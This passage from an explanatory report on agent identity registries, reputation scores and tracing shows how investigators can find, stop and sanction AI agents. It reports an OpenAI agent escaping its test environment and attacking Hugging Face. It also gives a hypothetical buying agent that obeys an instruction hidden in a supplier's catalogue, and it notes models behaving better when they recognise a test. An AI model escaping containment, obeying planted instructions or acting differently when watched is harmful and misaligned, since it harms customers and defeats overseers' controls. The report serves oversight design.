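The lease example assumes the investigator knows which version, software and settings A used. Often nobody outside the operator does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the evidence is split. The victim sees what an agent did but not who runs it. The company hosting the model sees which account made each request, but not what the agent did with the answer.

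One example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in its test. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the source from the attack traffic, and the link became clear only when the two investigations connected.

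Chocron and colleagues propose planting a "canary", a distinctive piece of text that the agent will read, such as a made-up reference code in a support message. An authorised investigator then asks the model's host to search its logs from a narrow period for the code, which identifies the account if it appears. An operator could use software to remove such codes from incoming messages, so the researchers also built canaries from things the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. In their tests, the exact codes almost always worked when the operator did not try to hide.

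The method works only if the agent is still reading messages and the host keeps logs. It doesn't cover models that operators run on their own computers. It also identifies only an account, which someone may have stolen, and doesn't show whether the model, the wrapper or the operator caused the harm.

Operators also have a reason to keep poor records. Arbel and colleagues observe that people who use or build AI systems face less risk of liability if nobody can trace the systems' actions to them. ARMS's rule of treating missing information as unknown is fair to a newcomer, but in a dispute it would reward an operator for deleting its logs. A registry could instead assign all the fault to the operator unless the operator produces evidence against a supplier. In the lease example, an operator without logs would get a full bad report instead of half of one, and would struggle to recover any of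 the $1,200. This would be hard on small operators that rent their models and can't make a supplier hand over its logs, but it would give them a reason to choose suppliers that agree to share them.

### Shared records and large firms

A shared record lets one bad actor harm many honest ones. Say that fifty services run version 3.1, which has 4,990 good reports out of 5,000. A rival opens a service on the same version, tells it to translate badly and has its own clients file 500 bad reports. The version's score drops from 99.8% to 90.7%, and all fifty honest services suffer. If the registry let one operator's services supply no more than 1% of the reports, the score would fall only to about 98.8%. The cap would also limit reports of a real fault, which may first appear at a single service. In such cases, the registry could rerun the job before it lowers the score.

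Operator records have a similar weakness when one company hosts agents for thousands of customers. If the registry treats the company as the operator, one customer's fraud counts against all the others. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called VERA that avoids a comparable problem with permissions. When one party withdraws its authorisation from a shared agent, the agent keeps any access it has through an independent route. A registry could likewise give each customer a separate record under the host's, and hold the host responsible only for what it controls, such as security and customer screening.

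Large firms gain the most from operator records. According to Birch, just over three million LEIs exist, while Moody's Orbis database tracks more than 625 million businesses. Most holders are firms required by regulation to have an LEI, rather than average small businesses. A marketplace that required one would shut out almost every small translation agency. Even without that rule, an established operator's new agent would start at 87% and a newcomer's at 50%. A large firm's long record can also hide a few frauds.

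A registry can reduce these advantages by accepting national registration numbers, letting newcomers post a deposit, and showing clients a firm's recent record for the kind of work they need. It can't remove them entirely, because a long record is better evidence than none.

Individuals who run their own agents also face a privacy risk, because the operator's record is a record of a person. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) gives the example of someone whose agent books a flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A service that could connect all of that person's agents would learn far more than it could from their web browsing. Flanagan points out that a service can often confirm that an agent has the authority to act without knowing who authorized it. For low-risk work, the registry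 may not need to list an operator at all. Chan and colleagues recommend that services keep admitting AI systems without IDs, though they might limit how fast such systems can make financial transactions. A translation marketplace could similarly accept anonymous agents for a $5 job paid on delivery, but require a verified operator before letting an agent hold a $5,000 prepayment.

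## What agent reputations can and cannot do for oversight

Clients consult an agent's record before hiring it, but platforms, regulators and incident investigators often need that record to respond to harm the agent has already done.

Suppose a small company runs Q, an agent that buys materials for workshops. Customers prepay, and Q picks a supplier and places the order. Q has 294 good reports out of 300. Between nine and five one Tuesday, it takes $300 from each of forty customers and tells them that their wood is on its way, but it sends the money to a fake timber merchant, and the customers lose all $12,000.

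The customers can't tell whether the company decided to steal the money, a thief copied Q's key, or the fake merchant hid an instruction in its online catalogue and Q obeyed it. Whoever oversees the market has to find the agent that acted, stop it, sanction someone and warn others exposed to the same fault.

### Finding the agent

Each customer has a confirmation message and a line on a bank statement. If Q starts a new sub-agent for every order, the forty complaints may have forty different identifiers and look like unrelated mistakes. The investigator needs a way to connect each sub-agent to Q and each payment to its order.

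Ordinary logs seldom show which agent was responsible for a bad outcome. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, point out that a log typically records that a payment went through, but not the user's instruction or the approvals that led to it. In one of their examples, a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The request passed through the user's agent, a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user can't tell which one to blame.

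Their proposal is an early draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It would give a whole job one tracking number, shared by four kinds of record:

- interaction records, of what the user asked for and approved;
- delegation records, of which agent passed authority to which, and within what limits;
- authorisation records, of every change in what an agent was allowed to do;
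- action records, of what happened at the bank or other service that carried out a request.

In Q's case, the delegation records would lead from the forty sub-agents to Q. The authorisation records would show whether somebody at the company had approved the fake merchant that morning. The action records would come from the bank, which logs the requests it receives, so the investigator wouldn't have to rely on Q's version of events. According to the draft, this approach fails if a service refuses to keep records or if everyone involved colludes.

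### Stopping it

To stop Q, the overseer needs to know which accounts and sub-agents Q can still use and who can cut off each one. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. An organisation that controls every agent in a system can shut Q down itself. In a marketplace that several organisations share, the agreed rules have to give somebody that power. On the open internet, no central authority has that power, so even after a registry revokes Q's identity, Q can keep dealing with anyone who doesn't check.

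Suppose an agent, Q, is defrauding five customers an hour. If every service checks Q's credential at each request, revoking the credential stops Q at its next request. If services rely on a saved copy for up to a day, Q could defraud up to 120 more customers.

Shutting Q down completely could also hurt customers whose genuine orders are still in transit, and often only the operator knows which orders those are. Freezing Q's payments first would stop the losses and give somebody time to take over the deliveries.

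### Sanctioning someone

If all forty customers file a bad report, Q's score under the registry formula falls from 98% to 86%, still far above a newcomer's 50%. A lower score wouldn't return the $12,000 either. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a national identity system for agents in China, argues that reputation can deter and inform but can't compensate a victim. Compensation requires that somebody be able to trace the action to a particular legal person.

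Knowing who registered the agent isn't enough, because a fraudster may have paid that person to do it. The overseer also needs evidence of fault, because the forty bad reports would look the same under all three explanations. If the company stole the money, the registry should cancel its record and a court should make it repay. If Q obeyed a hidden instruction, the main culprit is whoever set up the fake merchant, though the company may still be liable for letting an agent pay an unknown supplier without a check. The overseer must also find someone who can afford to repay the customers.

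### Warning others

Suppose the investigator finds the hidden instruction. Any buying agent that reads the same catalogue may be at risk, especially if it runs the same version of the model. To send a warning, the overseer needs to know the model version, the software that passed the catalogue to the model, and who else uses them. A complaint filed under Q's identifier contains none of this information.

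A developer that runs the model on its own servers can contact its customers, but nobody has a complete list of who runs a downloadable model. A public warning that included the full hidden instruction would give other fraudsters a working attack. The overseer could instead publish the fake merchant's name and address, and send the instruction only to developers who can test their models against it.

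### Limits set in advance

A marketplace can use records to limit losses before anything goes wrong. Its rules might look like this:

| Agent's completed orders | Most it may have in prepaid, undelivered orders | Orders a person checks before payment |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | $600 | All |
| 20 to 199 | $1,500 | One in five |
| 200 or more | $3,000 | One in 50 |

With 300 completed orders, Q could have at most $3,000 in undelivered orders, so it could defraud no more than ten customers before somebody noticed that the wood hadn't arrived.

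The last column is riskier because it relaxes the checks on the agents that attackers most want to take over. Suppose there is no spending cap, the marketplace picks orders to check at random, and every check of a fraudulent order exposes the fraud and stops the agent. Q defrauds an average of four of the forty customers if a person checks one order in five, and 27 if a person checks one in 50.

A good record is therefore a reason to drop the extra checks that newcomers face, but not the basic check on each consequential action. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar point about the identity systems now being built for agents, which can show who an agent is but not whether to let it proceed. Q's 98% doesn't show whether it should pay a particular merchant. Software could compare each payee with a list of verified suppliers and hold any payment to a payee not on the list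 until a person approves it.

If that rule covered only single payments above, for example, $1,000, Q could avoid it by making forty payments of $300. The rule should instead apply to the total Q pays a new supplier, so that the fourth payment, which brings the total to $1,200, triggers the check. The marketplace also has to run the check itself, because otherwise the company could approve its own fake merchant.

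Limits on an agent's autonomy can also tighten automatically. The 2026 Singapore Consensus describes an Amazon framework in which agents start under mandatory human oversight and lose some autonomy whenever the system detects a security problem.

### What a good record can't predict

An operator's record on small jobs is weak evidence of what it will do when more money is at stake. Suppose that of 100 operators, 75 are honest and 20 are careless. The other five do honest work on small orders but plan to disappear with the first prepayment over $5,000. A client who rejects everyone with a poor record excludes the 20 careless operators. The remaining 80 include all five who plan to steal, so their share rises from 5% to just over 6%. More small orders won't expose them, because their records are as good as those of the honest operators.

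The overseer could instead give an agent a simulated $5,000 order and see what it does. This wouldn't catch a human operator who intends to take over when a real order arrives. It could reveal a fault in the model, unless the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. The Singapore Consensus lists models' awareness of being tested among several growing tendencies that undermine human control, and says such behaviour is now a major challenge for safety testing. One of its research priorities is to develop tests that still work when a model recognises them.

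A model that notices a test may behave differently in it, so the overseer can no longer assume that good conduct in the test will carry over to real work. A registry should therefore show test results separately from client reports. It should also build its tests from real orders, with plausible suppliers and amounts, so that the tests are harder to recognise.

Downloadable models cause a different problem, because somebody can run one on a private computer without registering anything. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can use and modify these models without the developer's oversight, and that copies circulate on channels from mainstream hosting sites to dark-web forums. Developers can train a model to give its name when asked or put a hidden pattern in its weights, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether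 one model is a modified copy of another. These methods may help an investigator work out which model an agent ran, and so whom to warn, but they don't reveal who ran it.

Registries have the most influence over operators who want to use a market that requires registration. A bank can refuse to open an account for an unidentified agent, but a fraudster who only needs to send emails can ignore the registry.

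### What official and expert bodies are asking for

The Singapore Consensus came out of a meeting in May 2026 and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents makes traceable identity one of ten principles. Under this principle, an agent's identity should let others verify whom they are dealing with, let investigators trace its actions, and help somebody intervene when it causes harm. The agent's credentials should expire, stay with that agent, and cover only defined tasks.

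The companion report recommends that the model's developer announce material changes, such as further training, and that the operator then obtain a fresh attestation for the agent. It also recommends that cloud companies tie each credential to the environment where the agent runs, so that a stolen copy won't work elsewhere. Tying credentials this way would stop the thief who copied Q's key but not the hidden instruction, which works without a stolen credential.

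An agent may keep working after the session in which its user authorised it has ended. The report says organisations need a policy on whether the agent's credentials then expire, transfer or require new approval. It also says permanent credentials are impractical for short-lived sub-agents.

In their November 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues wrote that after an incident, investigators need to know which system was responsible and under whose authority it acted. They described proposals for verifiable identities, separate identifiers for each instance, and logs of what users had permitted. They judged the proposals too new for anyone to know whether they would work at scale, and made no policy recommendation.

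In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for people, devices and AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026). He said agencies had been moving towards giving every user as little access as possible, but an agent needs broad access to work independently. His office planned to begin pilots that autumn. The article compares the identity he wants to a digital birth certificate. A certificate issued only once would be out of date as soon as the agent's model changed, so the system would also need the fresh attestations that the Singapore Consensus recommends.

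The IETF is at an earlier stage. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) is a May request for an IETF session on auditing agents. It was marked as declined in July, but the IETF did schedule an exploratory session for its November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda ruled out presentations of draft solutions and set aside 30 of the 90 minutes for an open discussion of what a working group should cover.

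Flanagan reports that participants in another session at the same meeting discussed whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. Q's forty sub-agents would appear in the records as one agent or forty, depending on that choice. Flanagan also points out that people want to identify agents for different reasons, such as settling liability or keeping out malicious traffic, and that each reason requires different information.

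### Who may learn the operator's name?

The tracking number that helps an investigator connect Q's payments to its orders could also let companies follow a person's agent from one service to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different number for each service, or encrypting the number so that only a chosen auditor can read it. A log could hold a hash of each record instead of the record itself, though the log would still reveal that something happened and when.

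The Chinese system that Yifan He and colleagues describe takes this further by splitting knowledge of the operator between two government bodies. For an individual, it works as follows:

1. The person proves their identity to a service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The service gives the State Information Center, a separate public institution, a reference number but no name.
2. The Center links the reference number to the agent's key, and issues a credential stating that a verified person is behind the agent.
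3. When a service asks, the agent uses the credential to produce a fresh proof. The service keeps the proof but can't learn the person's name from it.
4. If the agent breaks the law, a legal authority can demand the reference number from the Center and then the name from the ministry.

For companies, a business register takes the ministry's place. The paper predates a public launch planned for the third quarter of 2026 and reports no results from actual use. Several of its authors work for organisations involved in the system.

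The argument for the design is that a marketplace can hold an anonymous operator accountable without having a name to sell or leak. The ministry's records contain only names and the Center's contain only agents, so a hacker who broke into just one of them could not match names to agents. Every trace requires two separate demands, which can leave two sets of records. This is good protection for someone whose agent looks for a new job or manages a medical condition, if they are mainly worried about companies.

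The system protects people much less against the state. Both bodies belong to the same government, and He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing technical prevents an authority with power over both from identifying people improperly, or in bulk. The system doesn't tell people when an authority has identified them, and no oversight body can currently combine the two sets of records to check a complete trace. The Center can also see which agents belong to the same unnamed person, so it can build a profile of what that person's agents do.

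A cryptographic design could require several keyholders to cooperate before anyone learned a name. The paper concedes that this would resist abuse better, although the state would probably appoint the keyholders. Its test for choosing between designs is that the state may reasonably hold the names if people have more to fear from private companies than from the state, but only in a country whose courts can restrain the authority that traces people. The paper doesn't say whether China passes this test, which matters because the safeguard is legal rather than technical.

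The split also makes things harder for victims. Q's customers couldn't look up the operator of an anonymous agent, and would have to persuade an authority to act. Forty people with evidence that the same agent cheated them all would have a better chance than one person who has lost $300, which is another reason to link their complaints. Victims who live abroad may get no help at all. He and colleagues expect countries with strong courts to refuse tracing requests from countries without them, unless the requests meet the receiving country's legal standards.

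### The power to exclude

Registration under the Chinese system is voluntary, but the pressure to register will grow as more services require it. A private registry could gain the same power if every marketplace consulted it, and its operator could then put a company out of business by revoking a credential.

This matters most when the company is innocent. If Q obeyed a hidden instruction, its operator may be able to fix the fault within a day and want to start trading again. A keeper that also sells its own buying agent would have a reason to delay Q's return. One safeguard is to let the keeper suspend an agent temporarily on suspicion, but require reasons and evidence for a permanent ban, with an appeal to somebody independent.

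Marketplaces could also accept credentials from several competing registries. A company that one registry had treated unfairly could then go to another, but so could a company that really had stolen $12,000. To keep the dishonest company from doing this, the registries would have to share their findings of fraud, but then one registry's mistake could shut an honest company out of all of them.
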